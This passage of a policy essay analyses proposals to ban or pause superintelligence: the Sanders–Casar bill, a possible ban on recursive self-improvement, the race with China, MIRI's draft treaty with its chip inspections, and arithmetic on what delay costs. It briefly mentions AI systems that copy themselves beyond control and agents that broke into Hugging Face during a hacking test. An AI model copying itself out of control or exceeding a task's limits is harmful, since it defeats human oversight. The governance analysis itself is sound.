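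Companies can therefore do useful work below the threshold. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled the leading American models with about a third of 10^25 operations. Casar is right that the bill would not pause all AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations instead, and its definition of superintelligence, as summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods.

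The pause alone would probably let OpenAI keep selling its existing models, since it restricts development. It is less clear whether OpenAI could still make those models safer. Retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests is also development, and a model that has already passed the threshold stays above it even if the retraining run is small. The bill needs an exception for such work, because the pause could otherwise prevent the safety improvements it was meant to allow time for.

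### The department, the charter and prison

The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a seat in the cabinet and an advisory board of AI experts. Once the department had written its rules, companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reports. Officials would monitor frontier systems from development onward.

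They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This is sensible if a company notices early that a model on isolated machines has become superintelligent, but it would help little with a system that has already copied itself elsewhere, which is the situation the sponsors fear most.

Companies would need a charter from the department, much as a bank needs one to take deposits. A charter gives officials a stronger threat than a fine, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. The summary of 3 September goes further and mentions the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government forces a company to dissolve. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

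Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, people are usually reckless when they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it. Suppose engineers tell an executive that the next training run has a 30% chance of producing a superintelligence, and she approves the run, hoping it won't. She did not intend to break the law, but a jury could find her reckless.

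The best argument for punishing recklessness as well as intent is that almost nobody would lose control of an AI on purpose, so a law that punished only intent would hardly ever apply. Recklessness is a reasonable standard for building a superintelligence, but a harsh one for the precursor traits when nobody has defined them precisely. An executive cannot weigh the risk that her model will be able to "deceive" until she knows what the word covers.

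Reason objects more broadly that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. Other laws do this too. Under federal law, knowingly possessing the smallpox virus carries a prison sentence of at least 25 years, even if the owner never infects anyone. The comparison supports the principle of the bill but not its drafting, because a laboratory can identify smallpox by sequencing the virus, and the offence requires that the owner knew.

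Reason also notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The missing definition matters little in S. 5493, because the operative rule prohibits automating or greatly accelerating AI research, but it would matter a great deal in a law that prohibited only recursive self-improvement.

### Objections to a permanent ban by one country

Daniel Castro of ITIF opposed the bill because of the benefits it might prevent. Other critics share the sponsors' fears but think they chose the wrong remedy. Marcus, responding to the announcement on 3 September, accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, possibly for several years, while people learn much more about regulation and alignment. He also wants an AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023. He therefore agrees with about half the bill, but opposes it because the ban would be permanent and the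 United States would be acting alone.

Congress could repeal the ban, but repeal normally requires both chambers and the president, and a determined minority of senators can usually block a bill. A company that had learned to control superintelligence could present its evidence only to legislators, who have many other priorities. Sanders said he wanted to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", but the bill would ban any system that exceeds people at most tasks, whether or not anyone can control it. Adding a condition for lifting the ban, similar to Aguirre's, would bring the law closer to its stated purpose and answer this half of Marcus's objection.

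A harder problem is that the United States might be acting alone. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss one with President Xi, but neither step makes the domestic ban conditional on an agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address what the United States should do if a Chinese company builds a superintelligence while American companies obey the law.

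The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, was more polite. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that a "more measured approach" was needed. Roll Call's report does not describe that approach. Three weeks earlier, Steinhauser had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, so he probably considers China's agreement more important than the sponsors do.

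### Support and prospects

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, even though it would halt much of their employers' work. According to Fortune, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

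These endorsements deserve some weight because the people making them know the work and risk annoying their employers, but they are weak evidence of how many colleagues agree. Scholz said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is also compatible with a prohibition that eventually ends.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump is also unlikely to sign it. He told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If S. 5493 does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

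### A short bill against recursive self-improvement

By November Casar was considering a narrower bill. The day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be "a really important priority" for the new Congress, Reason reported. He said it would apply "until we have better control on the situation". The narrower bill might therefore include a condition for lifting the ban, which the ban on superintelligence lacks, though he would still have to decide who judges when control is good enough.

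Casar thinks the short bill could "maybe even" attract Republicans. Its most likely appeal is that they could vote for it without creating a cabinet department, stopping every large training run or outlawing models that customers already use. Some people on the right also worry about superintelligence. Steve Bannon signed the 2025 statement against it and attended a conference on AI with Sanders in September. Hammond writes that the prospect of AI automating its own research has made superintelligence "an urgent question of national readiness". But someone worried about readiness might want the United States to automate research first, so this is only weak evidence of votes for a ban.

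When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, which does not define the term. Recursive self-improvement does have one advantage over superintelligence as a legal target, which is that it is something a company does. It leaves records of who started each training run, which model wrote the code and how many chips the experiments used, so an inspector does not have to guess what a model might be capable of. The drafters would still have to decide how much help from AI to allow.

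| Possible rule | What an inspector would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to build AI | Whether a model contributed at all | Covers ordinary coding assistants |
| A limit on the share of research that AI leads | Project records | "Leads" is a matter of judgement |
| A limit on how much AI speeds up research | Progress with AI's help compared with an estimate of progress without it | Estimates vary widely |
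| A person must approve each step | Signatures and logs | Approval can become a formality |
| A wait before a new model may work on its successor | Dates and access records | Older models can carry on |

A complete ban on using AI to build AI would be the simplest to write and the most disruptive. Developers routinely use one model to grade another's answers during reinforcement learning, or to write text for a later model to learn from. Academic researchers do the same on small budgets. Banning these practices would stop most current work on language models, including much safety research.

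The numerical limits would be hard to apply because nobody can yet measure the quantities well enough. If the law had forbidden AI to lead more than 10% of a company's research, Anthropic would have broken it at some point between February and August 2026. However, the company's own models produced the estimates, and a company facing prosecution would probably rate its models less generously. Speed is even harder to measure. METR's analysis of Anthropic gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, so both the prosecutor and a company accused of exceeding a limit of 1.5 could cite it as evidence.

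Requiring a person's approval would preserve some human direction, at least while there were few enough decisions to review. Suppose a company's agents propose 400 experiments a day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all takes more than 33 hours, which is a full day's work for at least four people. If the agents propose ten times as many, the company must hire about forty reviewers or start approving proposals unread. The law could require approval only for large experiments and for training runs that produce a new model, which are fewer and matter more.

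A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes is the easiest to check, and Anthropic has already adopted a short version. It would slow the use of each generation of models to build the next, but not stop it. A legislator who wanted a ban could combine the last two rules and forbid any model from starting or directing the training of a more capable one without a named person's approval. That is narrower than what most people understand by "Ban RSI", but a court could apply it.

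Even a perfect ban on using AI to help develop AI would not prevent superintelligence, since people could still build it themselves. If AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, removing that help would cut the company's pace to about 59% of its present rate (1 ÷ 1.7). The short bill would therefore slow progress at first. Its larger benefit would come later, by preventing a runaway acceleration in which each model builds a better one faster than people can check. The bill would not address other dangers. For example, a ban on recursive self-improvement would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve a hacking test.

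The Act also would not bind developers abroad. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratory leaders openly discuss AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

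## Rival countries, treaties and verification

Critics make the same objection to every policy described so far, from a total ban to a mild slowdown: if the United States holds back, China will go ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made it against Amodei's proposal within days of its publication, and senators of both parties made it against a halt to data centres. It rests on three premises:

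1. The rival is close enough behind to catch up.
2. The rival will not stop, even if the leader does.
3. A future in which the rival wins is worse than one in which both countries race and share the danger.

### How close is China?

Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Demis Hassabis said the same month that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

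By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. Comparisons of public models may understate the gap, because the leading American companies keep stronger models to themselves. The American lead in computing power is probably safer. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, calls that lead substantial and says the main task for democracies is not to squander it.

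The first premise therefore holds for any halt of a year or more. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, uses up only a small part of the lead.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the United States has an eight-month lead, meaning that China's best model today matches the best American model of eight months ago. Each country then moves at some fraction of its present pace. China draws level after

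lead ÷ (China's pace − American pace)

months. If the United States slows to half speed and China keeps its pace, the lead lasts 8 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 16 months. If the United States stops completely, it lasts 8 ÷ (1 − 0) = 8 months.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until China draws level | American delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 8 | 8 months |
| Half | Full | 16 | 8 months |
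| Three-quarters | Full | 32 | 8 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 32 | 16 months |

The last column shows how much progress the United States has given up. As long as China keeps its pace, this is always eight months, however gradually the United States slows. A country acting alone can choose how quickly to use up its lead, but it falls behind if it gives up more progress than that lead.

This is why Amodei says the lead limits how far democracies can slow down among themselves. Suppose American companies, at their present pace, are 12 months from the critical level of capability that he wants to delay by a year or two. At half speed they would reach it in month 24, but China, eight months behind, would reach it in month 20. To get there no later than China, the United States would have to keep to at least 12 ÷ 20 = 60% of its present pace.

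But if something also slowed China to three-quarters of its present pace, China would need almost 27 months to reach the same level, and American companies could take their full extra year and still get there first. Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on chip controls, which Anthropic asked for on the day his essay came out.

The calculation leaves out several factors, and copying may be the most important. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. A company that learns this way makes slower progress when it has no better model to imitate. If much of China's progress depends on copying, an American halt would also slow China, and the lead would last longer than eight months. However, a spy who stole the weights of the best American model would eliminate the lead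 immediately, so better security may protect it more than faster training does.

Chip controls slow China while it lacks good chips of its own, but they also give it a strong reason to make them. Each country's pace is also likely to change. If AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, an American company may reach a period of very fast progress first, and an eight-month lead would then be worth much more than it is now. Giving up the lead would mean losing more, but the period when a company was using it would also be more dangerous.

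### Would anyone stop if the others did?

When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, Hassabis said he thought he would. Amodei, the head of another leading laboratory, made a similar conditional statement in February.

Companies risk little by making such offers while nobody expects the condition to be met. Amodei has since put coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps and called stopping AI development infeasible. Still, negotiators can learn something from the offers, because a company determined to win whatever the consequences would have no reason to accept a pause on any terms, while one that races because it fears losing might accept a pause it could verify.

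The evidence about China is mixed. Leaders of Chinese laboratories talk openly about AI that improves itself, and their government did not join the more than 20 mostly European countries that called for binding safety measures in September. The United States did not join them either, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). A Chinese official who has heard President Trump say that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" has as much reason to believe that America would keep developing it as an American has to believe that China would.

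China would plausibly keep developing superintelligent AI if another country halted alone. There is much less reason to think it would reject an agreement to halt, since nobody has offered it one and seen it refuse.

### Would a Chinese victory be worse?

*The free world must prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, gives the standard argument against letting a rival country take the lead. It argues that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that an authoritarian government could use it to conquer the world and control its own people completely. Aschenbrenner also thinks that every month of lead matters for safety, because two countries in a tight race would abandon caution. On this view, a lead is valuable partly because the leading country can use some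 of it to slow down and work on safety.

Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also decide wars. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant, it is hard to see why the United States would still control it.

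The most awkward point for supporters of the race is that they need a superintelligence strong enough to settle the contest between the two countries, yet obedient enough that one of them wins rather than the superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky thinks it makes no difference who builds it, because he expects any superintelligence to kill everyone.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of overlooking the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and both end up less safe. The post argues that by emphasising hostility to China, he makes the race he fears more likely. This is a fair warning about how governments talk, but it does not show that China would slow down if Americans were friendlier.

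How much the third premise supports depends on what one compares. Suppose an American official rates a future in which the United States builds a controllable superintelligence first at 1, one in which China does so at 0.7, and a loss of control at 0. She thinks the United States would win a race four times out of five, but that haste would bring a 20% risk of losing control. If the United States stopped alone, China would win and could take more care, with a 10% risk. If both countries waited until the risk was 5% before they resumed, the odds of winning would stay as they are. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, her estimates are:

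- Race: 0.8 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75
- The United States stops alone: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- Both wait: 0.95 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.89

She should prefer racing to stopping alone, and a joint halt to either. She would prefer stopping alone only if she rated a Chinese victory above about 0.86. Other figures give different answers, but the general pattern holds for most of them. The race objection is a good argument against a permanent ban by one country, but not against a treaty that works.

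### What a treaty might contain

Scher and his technical governance colleagues at MIRI drafted such a treaty in November 2025. It closely resembles the shorter draft published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though its limit on unmonitored chips is 16 instead of eight. Scher's group also addresses its treaty to people who put the risk of extinction at only 10%.

Under Article I, members must not develop or deploy superintelligence and must prevent anyone within their borders from doing so. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, they must also forbid activities that "materially advance toward" it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a definition much like the second one in the Sanders–Casar bill. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to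 build superintelligence, so inspectors need not prove it.

Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both must agree to any new policy, and either can veto a decision by the technical body that runs the system day to day. That body can change a threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

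The training limits in Article IV are much stricter than those in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause runs of 10^25 operations or more.

| Training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, unless the technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Forbidden, with the same exceptions |

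A developer in the middle band would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data, and use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can visit. Companies could keep owning the chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would also track each new chip from the factory onwards. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a company's declared work to see whether the results match. If they couldn't determine what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

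Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, help people train them on scattered machines, or produce better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. Under Article IX, governments would interview researchers who used to work in restricted fields, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

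### Inspections and countries outside the treaty

Article X relies largely on national intelligence agencies, but also on whistleblowers, whom members would protect from retaliation and offer asylum. If someone has credible information about a suspect site, the council can order a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. A country could face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

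A serious flaw in this procedure is that the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, would face the weakest compulsory inspections. A challenge inspection needs the consent of everyone on the council, so either country could block one on its own territory. MIRI's draft is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. Even so, no country has ever requested one. MIRI's draft partly makes up for the veto by having both powers run their own verification programmes, and blocking an inspection would itself look suspicious.

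Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment to make them to countries outside the agreement, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Those countries could still rent computing power inside member countries, where inspectors could monitor its use. The authors expect most governments to join once the United States and China lead, because of the two countries' influence, a growing understanding of the risks, and the incentive of access to AI infrastructure. They estimate that without worldwide enforcement, even a joint American and Chinese halt would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

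If sanctions and other pressure failed, Article XII would allow members to sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware, including by military action. The article would apply to both members and outsiders. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression, but a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would have made no such promise. The drafters argue that stating the threat openly makes deterrence clearer and lets the treaty limit how force is used. An attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, use proportionate force, and stop when the danger had passed.

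### Why the restrictions spread

A treaty meant to prohibit only superintelligence can end up restricting chip design and university teaching, because each restriction covers a gap that the previous one leaves open.

Since nobody can tell which training run will produce a superintelligence, the treaty limits the size of every run. To enforce that limit, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Sixteen H100s would need about two years for a run of 10^24 operations, the largest the treaty normally allows, but better methods would shorten that time every year. As with the chip limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods. MIRI's staff choose to restrict the research, though they admit this is normally a bad idea.

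They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress in a single step. A treaty that didn't limit research might fail before its members noticed such an advance.

A shorter or looser agreement would not need all of this. Governments that wanted to delay superintelligence by two years, for instance, could cap training, count chips and accept some progress in methods. Most of the intrusive provisions are there because the drafters want a halt that can last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems and governments can prevent misuse.

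### What inspectors could find

Verification is easiest for the largest sites. Scher and colleagues think anyone can find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. The times below use their assumptions about the chips. These chips are somewhat faster than the ones used for the 100,000-chip machine earlier.

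| Chips hidden | Likely to be found? | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A country could hardly hide a training run as large as the biggest in 2026, but it might well hide a smaller one that still broke MIRI's limit. MIRI chose a low limit because it fears that a higher one would allow dangerous AI. The low limit makes cheating easier to attempt, though each violation would achieve less. A treaty with a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 operations would be far easier to verify, but it would protect people only if models trained below that limit stayed safe.

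Inspectors must also distinguish training from ordinary use. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow ordinary use. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction, because much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks. Devices built into the chips could eventually report how owners use the chips, but the draft estimates that secure devices will take two to five years to develop and relies on people on site until then.

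The draft assumed that the models of August 2025 were too weak for ordinary use of them to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption is now out of date. A year later, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. A company could now obey every limit on training while using its existing models to look for better methods, so inspectors would have to find out what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training them. MIRI's staff had warned that such monitoring would require more invasive measures and get harder the longer governments waited.

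Inspections would have drawbacks even if they worked. The drafters acknowledge that American and Chinese inspectors might learn trade or military secrets. The draft would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but a rival would trust those sites least.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the UN Security Council in September that the world must regulate AI as it once regulated the atom, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Much of the comparison is sound. Both technologies depend on scarce materials and specialised factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to print them. International nuclear inspectors operate more than 1,400 cameras and monitor over 700 declared facilities. Intrusive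 inspections have worked even between enemies, as when American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites.

Arms control treaties have even required countries to give up weapons they already had. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. In one way, a superintelligence treaty would be easier to accept than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so every member would give up the same thing.

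The computing power needed for a given model might shrink 3-fold every year, though, unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb. A finished model is also a computer file that someone can copy and carry away. AI chips are in enormous commercial demand, so inspectors would have to watch a busy private industry, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly watch a few specialised plants.

The greatest difference between a nuclear treaty and one on superintelligence is how much failure the world can tolerate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept many countries from building bombs, but India, Pakistan and Israel built them outside it, and North Korea left and built them too. People generally call the treaty a success because the world has survived nine nuclear powers. If MIRI's staff are right about superintelligence, a single failure would defeat the treaty's whole purpose. For those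 who think the danger is smaller or further off, a treaty with as many failures as the nuclear one could still provide several useful years of delay.

### What governments have said

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also said the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about climate change. Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "the responsible pacing of AI" and asked the leading countries to share information about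 emerging risks.

The next day Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for something close to what Trump had rejected. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei wanted countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Neither proposal would stop anyone from training a model. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI safety central to the G20's discussions when Britain leads the group in 2027.

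The American and Chinese speakers both resisted, for different reasons. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global structures. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, warned against "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models. Promoting open-source models would be hard to reconcile with a treaty like MIRI's, because nobody can inspect or recall a model once its weights are public.

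The US and Chinese governments have agreed on more in their direct talks than their UN speeches would suggest, though little of it is in writing. After Trump and Xi met in late September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The channel is the most concrete result so far. It might have been useful in July if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, but it does not limit what either country may build.

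Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safety guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) says the two men took opposite positions on international rules.

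Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement covers how armed forces use AI and would not slow the development of superintelligence.

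The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left the dispute over these limits unresolved. The limits help preserve the American lead, but they also encourage China to build a separate supply of chips, which foreign inspectors would find much harder to count.

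## What delay costs and what it buys

Even a halt that every country obeyed would delay the benefits of superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year, and if a superintelligence could cure most diseases, many of those who died during the halt would have missed a cure. Everyone else would wait longer for new science and higher incomes. In return, the halt would lower the chance of an irreversible disaster. Supporters of a total ban, a pause and a targeted prohibition all think some version of this trade is worth making.

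### A break-even calculation

Suppose a superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived, which is about the most generous assumption one can make for hurrying. The world has about 8 billion people, so a one-year delay would cost the lives of

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

of them. Suppose also that the superintelligence might kill everyone. Each percentage point off that risk saves 80 million lives on average, so the delay pays for itself, in the lives of people now living, if it cuts the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. Cutting it from 10% to 9% would be enough.

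Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Changed assumption | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| It would give each person it saved ten more years, while extinction would cost the average person 40 | 0.19 |
| The delay lasts ten years | 7.5 |
| People would accept a 0.5% risk of death to avoid the lost income | 1.25 |
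| Future people together count nine times as much as those now living | 0.075 |

Whether a delay is justified depends heavily on its length. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could not justify waiting ten years on these terms, even if the wait eliminated the risk. A lag between building the superintelligence and getting cures from it makes little difference, because a year's delay in building it still delays the cures by a year.

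Income could matter nearly as much as medicine. If superintelligence raised economic growth by ten percentage points a year, a one-year delay would leave people almost a tenth poorer at every later date. The 0.5% in the table is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much risk people would accept to avoid that loss. Waiting also leaves people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent.

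People differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, and an 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance. If both care only about their own survival, the 80-year-old needs a reduction in AI risk about 70 times as large to accept the same delay.

Giving weight to future people strongly favours delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, if they count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI should be judged by the same ordinary standards people apply to housing policy, medicine and even war. The objection is reasonable, because the 8 billion people now alive hardly affect the result of Bostrom's calculation. But a person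 can favour a delay while giving future people far less than equal weight. Anyone who would be sorry if her grandchildren were never born already gives them some.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In 2026 Bostrom approached the question from the opposite direction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

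(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

In practice people can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Bostrom's basic model gives the best wait in years as

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. At a starting risk of 50% it is 9.4 years. If safety work lowers the risk by only 1% a year, the answer in both cases is to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little.

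These short waits depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because people have an average of 40 years left. That rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. It is a fair average over the rest of people's lives, but it overstates deaths in the next few years because much of the world is young. At the actual rate of 0.75%, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years and the 9.4-year wait becomes 20. Those figures are somewhat too high, since the death rate of people now living will rise as they age, but the eight-month pause would still become a long one. Bostrom's advice to launch at once when the risk is low, or when safety research is making no progress, mostly still holds at the lower rate.

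#### The critics

Most critics object to what Bostrom left out. In his eight-month case, the launch goes ahead with a 19% chance of killing everyone. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this attitude reckless and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

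Readers on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointed out that living people care about their children's happiness and the world's survival as well as their own years of life. One reader reworked the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the eight-month case, they would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%, and would still expect to live another 1,008 years. The same reader noted that the reasoning behind the 97% result would equally justify killing 97% of people at random to give the rest 1,400 years of life.

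Bostrom replied that the result shows only what raises life expectancy, and that killing people may be different from letting technology advance. He also said that concern for existing people is only one part of a plausible moral view, and not the view he would hold all things considered. The paper says that it implies no particular policy. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the abstract says that building superintelligence is "like undergoing risky surgery", and a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life.

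### Does waiting make AI safer?

A delay improves safety only if people use the time for research on alignment, on how models work internally, or on better tests. How much progress is enough depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone if companies build it now | Share of that risk that a year's work must remove |
|---|---|
| 90% | Less than 0.1% |
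| 20% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 75% |
| Below 0.75% | More than all of it |

These figures count only living people and again assume that superintelligence would end all deaths. They explain much of the sharp disagreement about delay among well-informed people. Dean Ball puts the danger at about 0.01%, so by his estimate even a year's delay that removed all of it would save fewer lives than would be lost while waiting. Max Tegmark puts it above 90%, so almost any progress in reducing it during that year would justify the delay.

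*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In his scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control.

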